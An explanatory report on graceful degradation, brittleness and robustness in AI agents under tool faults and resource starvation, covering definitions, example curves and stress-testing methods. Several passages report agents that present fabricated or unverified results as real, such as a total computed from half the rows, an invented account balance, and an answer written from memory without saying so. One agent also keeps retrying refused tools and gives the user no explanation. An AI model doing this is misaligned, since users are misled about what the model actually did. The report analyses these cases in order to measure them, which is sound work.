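# Graceful degradation, brittleness and robustness in AI systems under rising interference and resource starvation

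## Systems under stress: the background

A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually as its working conditions worsen and remains useful despite the loss. A brittle system works well in good conditions but breaks down when they change slightly. Robustness, a broader term, is the ability to keep working despite external disturbances. Engineers used these terms long before today's AI. They now apply them to language models and the software agents that run on them because these systems must cope with noisy inputs, unreliable tools, failing hardware and limits on memory, time and money.

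In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when their tools stop working. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) They used fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults at a controlled rate to see how a system responds. A program placed between the agents and their tools interfered with the calls. One agent had a task about car prices and three tools, all of which denied it access. Its written reasoning included the remark "We have only three tools all denied previously" and the thought that it could stop, but it kept calling the tools with slightly different parameters until it had no turns left.

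The person who wanted the price would have seen nothing, not even an explanation. Another agent in the same experiment, working on a maps task, reported that it could not query its search tool and offered to try another approach. A third wrote a detailed comparison of two programming interfaces from memory, without a single successful call to the tool that should have supplied the facts, and nothing in the answer would have shown this to a reader.

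*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a worse case. An agent had to add up a company's revenue, but a truncated read gave it only half of the rows, with no error message. It reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

The choice of model also makes a difference. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the agent lacked a tool that its task required. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and gave the user three options, GPT-5.5 stated that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. Gemini 3 Flash made up a result without calling any tool. This single case shows the range of outcomes but is little evidence of how often each occurs.

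### Models, tokens, context and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building an answer over many such steps.

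The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at once. The instructions, the conversation, any documents and the model's own output so far must all fit inside it. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that define the network, but everything specific to the current task has to be in the context. Iannillo and colleagues gave their models a window of 16,000 tokens.

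A tool-using agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model writes a request, such as a database query. The surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. This continues until the model writes a final answer or the loop reaches a limit on turns or time. Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* describes how tool results, reasoning and messages accumulate in the context, and a long task can reach the token limit.

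In this loop, the model sees a tool failure only as text. It can respond to an error message, but if it receives half a table that looks complete, it has to infer the problem. The stakes are also higher than in a chat because an agent books, transfers, writes and deletes. As *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) points out, its mistakes therefore have effects beyond the text it produces.

### Faults, errors and failures

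Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, has a settled vocabulary for such events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A fault is the established or presumed cause of something going wrong. An active fault produces an error, which is a wrong internal state. The system fails if the error spreads and makes the service it delivers wrong.

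In the revenue case, the truncated read was the fault. The error was the incomplete set of rows in the agent's context, and then the sum the agent computed from them. The failure came when the agent reported $32,000. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system boundary. For the tool that read the data, the truncated read was already a failure, which became an external fault for the agent. For a second agent that built a forecast on the $32,000, that figure would in turn be a fault.

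The chain often stops early. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. An error can disappear because the system never uses the incorrect part of its state, or overwrites it first. Redundancy, whether deliberate or accidental, can also stop an error. An agent that had checked the number of rows with a second tool might have carried the same error briefly and still delivered the right total. Avižienis and colleagues warn that routinely masking errors can hide a progressive loss of the redundancy that masks them.

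Failures also differ in whether anyone hears about them. A signalled failure comes with a warning and an unsignalled one does not. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, illustrate the unsignalled kind with a user who asks for an account balance. The tool returns the status "ok" and, in place of the balance, the string "#Zx!!". The agent can then

- report that the service returned an unreadable value, which is true;
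- reply that it has no access to account balances, which is false, since it has a tool for exactly that;
- pass on the garbled string with a caution;
- state a balance of $4,182.30, which it invented, or pass on the string as if it were the balance.

Only the first reply tells the user what happened.

The older and newer literatures use "silent failure" in conflicting ways. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers nothing at all, as the car-price agent did. Work on agents mostly uses it for wrong or worsening output that carries no error signal, as in the revenue case. The second sense is the one that matters for systems under stress.

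Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a file the agent has no permission to read, recurs on every call until someone repairs the cause. A transient fault, such as a momentary network outage, is brief and goes away without intervention. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often in bursts. (Avižienis and colleagues instead use "intermittent" to cover both transient physical faults and software faults that are hard to reproduce.) Whether retrying makes sense depends on the kind of fault. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of the retries, but a refused permission never cleared.

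To find out which kind of fault is common, Iannillo and colleagues classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. Of the failures they could use, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. The true share of permanent faults is probably lower, because people rarely report a problem that has vanished by the time they look again. The agents, however, behaved as if faults were transient. In the reasoning traces the researchers examined, no agent worked out that a fault was permanent, and they usually adjusted the parameters and repeated the call, or tried a neighbouring tool.

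### Stress and the performance curve

Stress is any condition that makes a system's task harder to carry out and that a tester can increase in steps. It comes in two kinds. Interference disturbs the system's inputs, memory, tools or components through noise, distracting text, faults or damage. Resource starvation withholds compute, memory, numerical precision, time or budget that the system needs.

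Interference easily turns into resource starvation. The car-price agent used up its turns retrying refused calls. In another run of the same experiment, an agent repeated a failing call 12 times in a row, and the run used 47,761 tokens.

A performance curve plots performance against the level of stress. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) measured a simple one by randomly rejecting an agent's tool calls with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Performance was noticeably lower at 0.1 for tasks of every length and difficulty, and lower again at 0.3, with the largest drops on long tasks and tasks with many decoys. With only three points, the curve shows a decline but not whether performance falls smoothly or drops suddenly somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3.

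Long tasks plausibly suffer more, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls, all of which must succeed, and each fails independently with probability $p$. Without retries, the chance of completing the task is $(1-p)^{10}$, which is 35% at $p = 0.1$ and 3% at $p = 0.3$. If the agent retries each failed call once, with the same chance of failure, the chance of completion rises to $(1-p^2)^{10}$, or 90% and 39%. The retry acts as a reserve, spare capacity that absorbs stress before it affects the output. Retries help only with transient faults, however. If the faults are permanent, the retries fail too, so the chance of completion stays at 35% and 3% and the agent has fewer turns left.

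The shape of a curve also depends on what the tester counts as performance. In the experiment of Iannillo and colleagues, the agent that openly reported its broken maps tool scored 0 out of 10 on every measure, because its answer wasn't based on any tool result. The agent that compared two interfaces from memory scored 4.4 for the task. A curve built from those scores would put the second agent well above the first, but a user who needs to know whether to rely on the answer would need the opposite ranking. Once the measure is fixed, performance may fall gradually, steeply and early, or steeply after a long stretch of near-normal results.

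### Where the two terms come from

The phrase "graceful degradation" was in use in fault-tolerant computing by the mid-1980s at the latest. *Inexact Agreement* (Mahaney and Schneider, 1985) includes it in its subtitle. The phrase rests on the idea of a degraded mode, in which a system that performs several functions loses some but continues to provide the rest. The system's specification can name such modes in advance, for instance slow, limited or emergency service.

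*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) formalises this idea as a relaxation lattice. The designer lists the constraints the program should satisfy and writes a specification for each combination. The more constraints hold, the stricter the specification. While the program can satisfy the strongest set, it must behave in the preferred way. When a crash or a broken network connection leaves it able to satisfy only a weaker set, the specification also permits some undesirable but tolerable behaviour. For example, a queue should hand out its oldest item, but if another process has locked that item, the relaxed specification allows the queue to hand out the oldest unlocked one.

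Degradation is graceful in this scheme because the designer has decided beforehand how the system should behave at each step down. But ten constraints that can each hold or lapse give up to 1,024 combinations, and a later presentation, *Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems*, objected that the lattice grows exponentially while the designer has to specify a response for every point in it.

Neural-network researchers of the 1980s also used the phrase "graceful degradation", but for a property that nobody had to specify because it followed from how their networks stored information. These networks often stored a memory or concept as a distributed representation, a pattern across many units, each of which took part in many other patterns. If a network stores "dog" in a single unit, losing that unit deletes the concept. If it spreads "dog" over several hundred units, losing a few slightly blurs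 that pattern and many others, but the network still gives roughly correct answers. Supporters counted this in favour of the approach as a model of the brain, where small injuries seldom erase one isolated memory. Researchers had to find out by experiment how gradual the decline was.

"Brittleness" became the usual complaint about expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A program for diagnosing one group of diseases could do well on typical patients but return a confident and absurd diagnosis for a patient with something else, because none of its rules identified cases outside its competence. The glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* attributes brittleness to such narrow expertise, to assumptions that designers make without noticing (such as that users will write grammatical sentences),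 and to a limited range of training data. The term spread from hand-written rules to machine learning because of this last cause.

*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey centred on computer vision, joined the two histories by redefining the older term. It defines graceful degradation in a machine-learning model as limiting the drop in performance as the data move further from the model's training data. Dymond worries mainly about models' confidence in their errors, because image classifiers often assign high probability to wrong labels when a picture is unlike anything in their training set. A drone surveying a coastline after a tsunami might therefore degrade gracefully by reporting low confidence to its operator, or by reporting that an area is flooded without naming the type of land under the water.

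Dymond's definition concerns unfamiliar inputs to a system whose components all work as designed, whereas the engineering sense concerns ordinary requests to a system that has lost some of its parts. The contrast is not absolute, since Herlihy and Wing also covered mistimed reads and security breaches, in which no part need be broken. But an engineer can count crashed servers and plan a response to each loss, while nobody can list the unfamiliar inputs in advance, and "distance from the training data" has no natural unit. Dymond's definition also concerns the size of the drop in performance more than its shape. A classifier that lost very little accuracy over a wide range of strange images, then lost the rest all at once, would satisfy the definition until the sudden drop.

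## Three ways of failing, and how to tell them apart

A tester can describe most failures by the level of stress at which performance falls and how steeply it falls. Before the test, the tester sets a failure threshold, the performance below which the system counts as failed. The point of failure is the stress level at which performance crosses that threshold. The width of the fall is the range of stress over which performance drops from 90% to 10% of its unstressed level, and a narrower range means a steeper fall.

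When a system degrades gracefully, its performance falls gradually over a wide range of stress, and it remains useful for much of the decline. In brittle failure, performance drops steeply at a low level of stress. In robust but sudden failure, the drop is just as steep, but performance stays close to normal until the stress is high. In the remaining combination, called early decline here, performance starts to fall under slight stress and keeps falling slowly.

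### Three example curves

An S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers can represent all three ways of failing:

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left((x-m)/s\right)}$$

Here $P$ is performance, $x$ is stress on a scale from 0 to 100, $m$ is the stress at which performance is 50%, and $s$ controls the steepness. Performance is 90% at $m - s\ln 9$ and 10% at $m + s\ln 9$, so the width of the fall is $2s\ln 9$, or about $4.4s$. The table gives the scores of three imaginary systems.

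| System | $m$ | $s$ | Width of the fall | Stress 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, graceful degradation | 50 | 15 | 66 | 97% | 88% | 66% | 34% | 16% | 6% |
| B, brittle failure | 20 | 2 | 9 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C, robust but sudden failure | 70 | 2 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 8% | 0% |

(A scores only 97% with no stress at all. Measured from that level, its fall is about 62 wide.)

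Graceful degradation is not always the better way to fail. At stress 60, C scores 99% and A only 34%. A overtakes C at about stress 73, where both score 18%, and its lead never exceeds 12 percentage points. A's visible decline does give an operator time to react, whereas an operator could not tell from C's score at stress 60 that it would collapse at 70.

The ranking also depends on the failure threshold. With a threshold of 50%, A fails at stress 50 and C at 70. If a score as low as 10% is still useful, A fails at 83 and C at 74.

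This formula doesn't fit early decline well. A curve with $m=20$ and $s=15$ falls early and gradually, but it starts at 79%, so the system looks mediocre before any stress is applied. The earlier calculation for a task whose steps must all succeed is a better model. A success rate of $r$ per step gives $r^n$ over $n$ steps, a curve that starts to fall at the first step. For any $r$, this curve takes about 22 times as many steps to fall to 10% as to fall to 90%. For C, the stress level at 10% is only 1.13 times the level at 90%.

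Real agents show both kinds of curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine language models on four families of synthetic tasks, with the number of steps as the stress. The $r^n$ curve fitted better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family. In the other eight, performance held up until a critical length and then dropped.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 100%, 100%, 87% and 13% of trials at 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, much like C. Llama-3.1-8B scored 100%, 73%, 7% and 13%, closer to B. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored zero at every length, so its flat curve isn't evidence of stability. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 trials, too few to distinguish 7% from 13%. These models are fairly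 old, and current agents can handle much longer tasks.

### What authors mean by "brittle"

Many authors call any steep fall in performance brittle, no matter how much stress it takes to cause it. In their usage, C is as brittle as B. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) calls a component brittle if it works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, however wide those bounds are.

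*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines brittleness more loosely, as the degradation of performance when inputs depart from the training distribution. This definition doesn't require a steep decline either, so it also counts A as brittle, along with almost every system that learns from data.

Some disagreement about whether AI is brittle comes from this choice of definition. Lohn tested five image classifiers on a thousand photographs degraded in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches. Each type of degradation was applied at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, so Lohn concluded that the networks were less brittle than their reputation suggests. Under the looser definition, the same results would count as evidence of brittleness because accuracy fell.

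Lohn's curves also show that how a system fails depends on the kind of stress it is under. The Inception network held up comparatively well against noise but did poorly on brightened and darkened images.

How steep a decline looks also depends on the units of stress. Lohn covered part of each picture with a single square and plotted accuracy against the length of the square's side. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, partly because doubling the side quadruples the covered area. A tester who calls a fall steep therefore has to state the unit of stress.

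### Hardness, ductility and their ratio

*Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) tries to quantify brittleness using terms from materials science. Adding impurities to a pure metal can make it stronger but more likely to snap. Similarly, the paper argues, more efficient but more sensitive components can improve a system's normal performance while making it worse at handling abnormal conditions.

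Their framework starts from a system's tolerance, the range of conditions it is meant to handle. Stress is how far a parameter exceeds that range, so a system within its tolerance is under no stress. (The stress scale for A, B and C starts from ideal conditions instead.) Hardness is performance within tolerance, ductility is performance beyond it, and brittleness is hardness divided by ductility.

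For example, keeping some bandwidth in reserve makes a phone network less hard but more ductile. The network can serve fewer users on a normal day, but it cuts off fewer calls in progress when capacity drops.

Bush and colleagues combine the two in a formula for how useful the system is overall:

$$\text{Utility} = P[x \in T]\,H\,U_{\text{normal}} + P[x \notin T]\,D\,U_{\text{robust}}$$

$T$ is the tolerance, $P[x \in T]$ is the probability that conditions stay within it, and $P[x \notin T]$ is the probability that they don't. $H$ is hardness and $D$ is ductility. The two $U$ terms measure how much the user values performance inside and outside normal operation.

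Brittleness, the ratio of hardness to ductility, is a poor guide to the shape of a curve. Suppose the tolerance ends at stress 40, and take hardness as the average score from 0 to 40 and ductility as the average score from 40 to 100. (Bush and colleagues draw both as areas under the curve, but averages are easier to compare when the ranges differ in length.) A has a hardness of 86%, a ductility of 26% and a brittleness of 3.3. C has a hardness of 100%, a ductility of 50% and a brittleness of 2.0. C, which has a cliff, scores as less brittle than A, which slopes gently, because the cliff is so far beyond the tolerance that C performs perfectly for half of the remaining range.

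If the tolerance ends at 70 instead, the order reverses, with a brittleness of 6.8 for A and 21 for C, even though neither curve has changed. The ratio depends heavily on where the designer sets the tolerance, and it contains no term for steepness. A system can also get a low brittleness by performing poorly under normal conditions. One that scores 10% under all conditions has a brittleness of 1, lower than A or C at either tolerance.

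The utility formula handles that last case better, since low hardness reduces utility. It also shows how much graceful degradation is worth. With the tolerance at 70 and equal value on performance inside and outside it, A is more useful than C only if stress exceeds 70 more than 85% of the time. If each point of performance beyond the tolerance is worth ten times as much, for example because the system runs a hospital's backup power, the figure drops to 37%. (Both figures assume that stress is spread evenly within each range.)

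### Stretching past the boundary

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, also draws on materials science but is more interested in how a system can avoid the fall in performance altogether. His *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. These boundaries can be blurred and can move, unlike a tolerance in a specification, and the people responsible for a system are often overconfident about where the boundaries are.

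Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its boundaries. For example, emergency room staff respond to a mass-casualty event by bringing in new resources, changing how they work together and reordering their priorities. If they only treated everyone more slowly and less well, that would be graceful degradation.

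Software companies do something similar during an outage. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes operators who face a failure that no manual covers. They might add servers by hand, redirect traffic or change a configuration. The software could handle the failure only with its operators' help.

Graceful degradation describes how a system moves down its curve. In Herlihy and Wing's relaxation lattice, the designer specifies each step down in advance. Graceful extensibility changes the curve. Suppose C's operators notice the growing load at stress 65 and add enough capacity to move the midpoint of the fall from 70 to 90. At stress 75, C then scores over 99% instead of 8%.

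This takes a different kind of preparation from planning a response to each fault. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) argues that the capacity to adapt has to exist before the surprise comes. Space shuttle mission controllers became skilled at handling anomalies even though they expected that the next one would not match any they had practised.

The same essay discusses an argument by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle that optimising a system makes it robust to the disturbances its designers anticipated and fragile to others. If so, a system could resemble C under the stresses in its test suite and B under one nobody anticipated.

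Woods's *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* argues that automated systems are more brittle than their owners realise, and that they fail less often than they otherwise would because people supply the extra capacity they lack. Surfing Complexity went further in 2021, claiming that nobody could write software that adapts to novel failures. That claim is less clear-cut now that agents can switch tools or write a new script mid-task. But adapting well also requires recognising that the usual approach has stopped working, and the agents that kept retrying refused tool calls did not recognise this.

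Woods relies mainly on case studies of hospitals, spaceflight, military organisations and internet services. They are good evidence that the ability exists and that organisations can lose it, but they don't provide a scale for comparing two systems. An ordinary stress test can't provide one either if the tester holds resources, rules and staff fixed, because that excludes the changes Woods is interested in.

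Recent AI research has borrowed the term "graceful extensibility" for something narrower. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods for controlling simulated household robots and measured graceful extensibility as the highest stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a robot still met minimum standards. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. In this report's terms, the score is a point of failure. It doesn't show whether performance fell gradually or steeply, and a robot could score well without finding any new resources or ways of working.

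### Sudden as stress rises, or sudden in time

A performance curve compares separate trials at different levels of stress, and it can drop sharply from one level to the next. A single run can also go wrong suddenly while the stress stays the same. A system can show either kind of sudden change without the other.

Overloaded queues combine a sharp threshold with a slow decline. A service that can process 100 requests a minute keeps up indefinitely at 99. At 101, it falls behind by only one request a minute, so hours may pass before users notice the growing delay.

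The reverse is also common, with average performance falling smoothly as stress rises even though each run either succeeds or collapses. A's score of 34% at stress 60 could mean that each run completes about a third of the work, so every user gets something, or that about a third of the runs complete everything and the rest achieve nothing.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) separates these possibilities with a Graceful Degradation Score, which gives weighted credit for each part of a task that an agent completes. In one programming task, an agent could earn 0.25 for finding the cause of a slow database query, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, and 0.20 each for keeping the data intact and passing the tests. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Partial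 credit has to match what the user can use, though, and code that fixes the query but fails its tests may be useless until someone repairs it.

To detect collapse within a run, Khanal and colleagues looked at which tools an agent had used in its last five calls and computed the entropy, a measure of how mixed the choices were:

$$H(t)=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of recent calls that went to tool $i$. Five calls to the same tool give an entropy of 0, and five calls to five different tools give about 1.6. The Meltdown Onset Point is where entropy is high and has just jumped, supposedly marking the change from coherent work to disorder. Among ten open models, the most capable had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to those models' more ambitious plans.

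Khanal and colleagues count endless repetition of the same call as a form of meltdown, but this detector can miss it because repetition lowers entropy. The car-price agent that kept retrying refused tools could have continued until its turns ran out without triggering the alarm. A capable agent might also trigger the alarm by legitimately switching to more varied work, so the 19% is best read as a rate of abrupt changes in tool use.

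Mittal's data could similarly be mistaken for gradual degradation. Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, but agents rarely recovered after their first error. If each run fails abruptly at a different step and doesn't recover, the average across runs still declines smoothly.

### Reversible and lasting damage

A performance curve normally shows what happens as stress rises, but performance may not follow the same curve back when stress falls. Bush and colleagues distinguish between reversible strain, from which a system recovers, and plastic strain, which leaves it permanently degraded. Hysteresis is an intermediate case, in which performance depends on the system's history as well as on the current stress. The system can recover, but only if stress falls well below the level at which it failed.

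Suppose C collapses when stress rises to around 70 and recovers only when stress falls to around 50. At stress 60, it scores 99% as stress rises but less than 1% as stress falls after the collapse. A test that only raises the stress would miss this difference.

One of Bush's examples is slotted ALOHA, a protocol in which many devices share a channel and send data in fixed time slots. If two devices choose the same slot, their messages collide and both must try again later. A burst of traffic leaves a backlog of retries, which cause more collisions, so the channel can stay jammed after the burst ends.

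AI pipelines can get stuck in a similar way. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) models a system that has to check each output before a deadline. Under heavy load, some outputs miss the deadline and go out unchecked, and each of these creates $\alpha$ further items of work on average. The extra work delays more checks, which lets more unchecked outputs through. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, the backlog can sustain itself, and reducing the incoming load is no longer enough to clear it. Someone has to block the unchecked outputs or reset the system.

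In an experiment with real processing times and deadlines, van Rooyen observed the sudden collapse and the delayed recovery, but the experiment was designed to include feedback from unchecked outputs. The result supports the claim that such feedback can trap a pipeline, but it doesn't show how many deployed systems contain it.

Conversations with language models can leave lasting effects too. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman measured what remained as

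$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w),$$

the probability that the model gives the wrong answer $w$ after the attempted recovery, minus the probability it gives $w$ in a fresh conversation. For Mistral-7B on one benchmark, the gap was still 0.66 after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure.

The test covered seven models and two benchmarks, giving 14 combinations. Repairs that kept the conversation in the context, such as a retraction or an instruction to verify the answer, restored normal behaviour in only two or three of them. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and removing the history worked in all 14. The last result was almost guaranteed, because removing the history gives the model almost the same input as a fresh conversation.

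This counts as hysteresis if the stress is the user's insistence, which has ended while its effect persists, but not if the stress is the false text in the context, which is still there. Either way, the model's weights are unchanged, so the damage lasts only as long as the conversation.

### Worse answers and harmful ones

So far in this report, lower performance has meant less useful work. A system under stress can also start to act unsafely or make false statements, and a task success curve may not show either problem.

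In the household-robot experiments, the methods Reflexion and CoPAL completed 56.3% and 55.8% of their tasks. But Reflexion's recovery cost, a measure of the extra planning, movement and risk a robot takes on after something goes wrong, was almost five times CoPAL's. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* therefore tracks safety violations separately from task success.

Its overall stress curve then partly merges them again. For each requirement, including safety, the researchers compute a ratio that falls below 1 when the robot does not meet it, then average the lowest few ratios. If the two lowest were 0.5 for safety and 1.6 for task progress, their average would be 1.05 and the robot would count as acceptable, although its safety violations were twice the permitted level. A separate failure threshold for safety would prevent this.

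Honesty also needs its own curve, because an accuracy score counts a false answer planted by the user as an ordinary mistake. In Shnaidman's experiment, the false answer the user had pushed was the models' top choice in 41.2% of cases when they had no trusted evidence against it. Adding such evidence reduced this to 4.3%.

Whether a system admits its failures can matter more than the shape of its curve. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point to the user, an admitted failure 0, and a convincing false answer −1. At stress 60, A scores an average of 0.34 points per question if it admits its failures and −0.32 if it gives convincing false answers. At stress 75, C has collapsed and answers only 8% of questions correctly, but if it admits failure on the rest, it scores 0.08, which is better than A's −0.32.

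## How to measure the point of failure

Systems A, B and C came with formulas, but a tester working on a real system has only a set of runs, each of which succeeded or failed, and has to reconstruct the curve from them. Several of the tester's choices can create a cliff in the curve or flatten one, so it helps to make them in a fixed order and, as far as possible, before seeing any results.

### The procedure

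The tester sets the failure threshold before the test, since anyone setting it later may be tempted to choose one that the favoured system passes. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) makes a similar argument about banks and other regulated firms. UK financial regulators require these firms to set an impact tolerance, the largest disruption to an important service that they could accept, and a firm may express it purely as the length of an outage. A credit-scoring model applied to an unfamiliar type of customer never breaches such a limit, because it keeps returning scores on time even as they become less accurate. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a running model must be to count as failed. The paper doesn't test its proposed framework, but the same rule applies directly to a stress test.

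A failure threshold can be absolute, such as 80% of tasks completed, or relative to the system's unstressed score. An absolute threshold suits a buyer who needs a certain level of service, while a relative one shows how well a system keeps the ability it started with.

The tester then picks one stress and a unit for it, and keeps everything else constant, which is hard to do. For example, longer tasks also fill more of the context window, so a curve plotted against task length may partly show the effect of a crowded context.

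Raising the stress in large steps first and then filling in the gaps is efficient. Suppose someone tests C at stress levels of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. The score is 99% at 60 and 1% at 80, so it drops somewhere between them, but any steep enough curve fits these points and the width of the drop remains unknown. A second round at 65, 70 and 75 gives 92%, 50% and 8%, which determines both the midpoint and the steepness.

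Each level needs repeated runs. If the true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 15 independent runs, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. Repeating the same task is less informative than these figures suggest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks, most of which each model had attempted several times. If every run were an independent draw at the success rate predicted from the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.6, for example, six runs of one task carry as much information as 1.5 independent runs. Adding new tasks is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones.

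With the results in hand, the tester fits a curve. If the S-curve from the previous section fits, the point of failure for any threshold $\tau$ is

$$x_\tau = m + s\,\ln\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}.$$

At a threshold of 80%, this puts A's point of failure at 29 and C's at 67. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refit the curve, and do this about a thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval for the point of failure and another for the width of the fall. Plotting the raw scores over the fitted curve is also useful, because if a system's scores decline early or level off for a long stretch halfway down, they don't follow an S-shape and the formula will misplace the point of failure.

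The point of failure is harder to locate when the score falls gradually than when it falls steeply. Near the midpoint, an error of 10 percentage points in the measured score shifts the estimated point of failure by about 6 units of stress for A, but only 0.8 for C.

Finally, the tester lowers the stress through the same levels and records where performance recovers. The system has to keep its state, such as its queue, memory or conversation, throughout this part of the test. If every trial starts fresh, the results on the way down will match those on the way up apart from chance, even if the deployed system would behave differently. The tester also has to stay at each level long enough for slow failures to appear, such as the queue that falls behind by one request a minute. The report should give both numbers for the version of C that collapses at around 70 and recovers only at around 50.

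### What each measure leaves out

Most studies reduce the curve to one number. The table applies several common measures to the three example systems.

| Measure | A, graceful | B, brittle | C, robust but sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained share of accuracy at stress 20 | 91% | 50% | 100% |
| Retained share of accuracy at stress 75 | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Midpoint | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Area under the curve, 0 to 100 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
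| Largest drop between levels 20 apart | 32 points | 50 points | 99 points |
| Largest drop between levels 2 apart | 3 points | 23 points | 23 points |
| Width of the fall | 66 | 9 | 9 |

The retained share is the cheapest, since it needs only one stressed condition. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, with and without injected faults, and computed

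$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right),$$

accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. The division separates robustness from ability, so an agent that drops from 90% to 81% gets the same 0.9 as one that drops from 40% to 36%. But the fault probability was always 0.2, and most models scored close to the maximum. For those models, the result shows only that any steep fall lies beyond 0.2. With one level it is also impossible to tell A from C, and which of them looks better depends on the level, as the first two rows of the table show. The cap introduces a small bias too, because a lucky run with faults can't raise the score above 1, while an unlucky one lowers it.

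Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, used the midpoint. They were interested in analog chips, which could run neural networks with far less energy than digital ones but make small random errors as they compute. They simulated these errors by adding noise after every layer of an image classifier, raised the noise, and fitted a version of the S-curve that starts at the network's peak accuracy $a_{\max}$ and ends at the accuracy of guessing, $a_{\min}$:

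$$F(\sigma)=a_{\min}+\frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{(\sigma-\mu)/s}}$$

The midpoint noise level $\mu$ is the noise $\sigma$ at which accuracy is halfway between the two. The fit uses all the data and accounts for variation between networks, so it gives an error estimate for $\mu$ and is more stable than picking the single data point closest to the halfway mark.

The same fit produces the steepness $s$, but Wang and colleagues compare robustness by $\mu$ alone, so a network that fails abruptly and one that fails gradually would tie if their midpoints matched. The midpoint also doesn't measure peak accuracy. Some of their networks rounded internal values to a grid, and coarser grids raised the midpoint while lowering the peak. The midpoint is the noise level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to chance, which is 10% with ten categories. A network that peaks at 90% therefore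 scores 50% at its midpoint, while one that peaks at 50% scores 30%. The second network could have the higher midpoint and still be the worse choice at any noise level a user is likely to meet. Wang and colleagues address this by plotting peak accuracy next to the midpoint.

A symmetrical S-curve assumes that performance levels off at the bottom in the same way as it started to fall at the top. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, drop this assumption. They plot error instead of accuracy, as a multiple of the error without noise, and fit a Gompertz function, which biologists use for growth:

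$$f(x)=d+(a-d)\,e^{-e^{-b(x-c)}}$$

The error rises from a floor $d$ to a ceiling $a$ at a rate set by $b$, and it grows fastest at noise level $c$. At $c$ the curve has completed only 37% of its rise, so it approaches the ceiling slowly. Levene and Harris also mark the end of the initial flat stretch at the knee, the point before $c$ where the curve bends most sharply.

The knee can show whether a model's error stays flat at first as noise rises. With noise on all inputs, the breast-cancer classifier had its knee at zero, which means its error grew from the start. But the knee is not a failure threshold. The network that predicted cancer death rates already had almost 18 times its baseline error at the knee.

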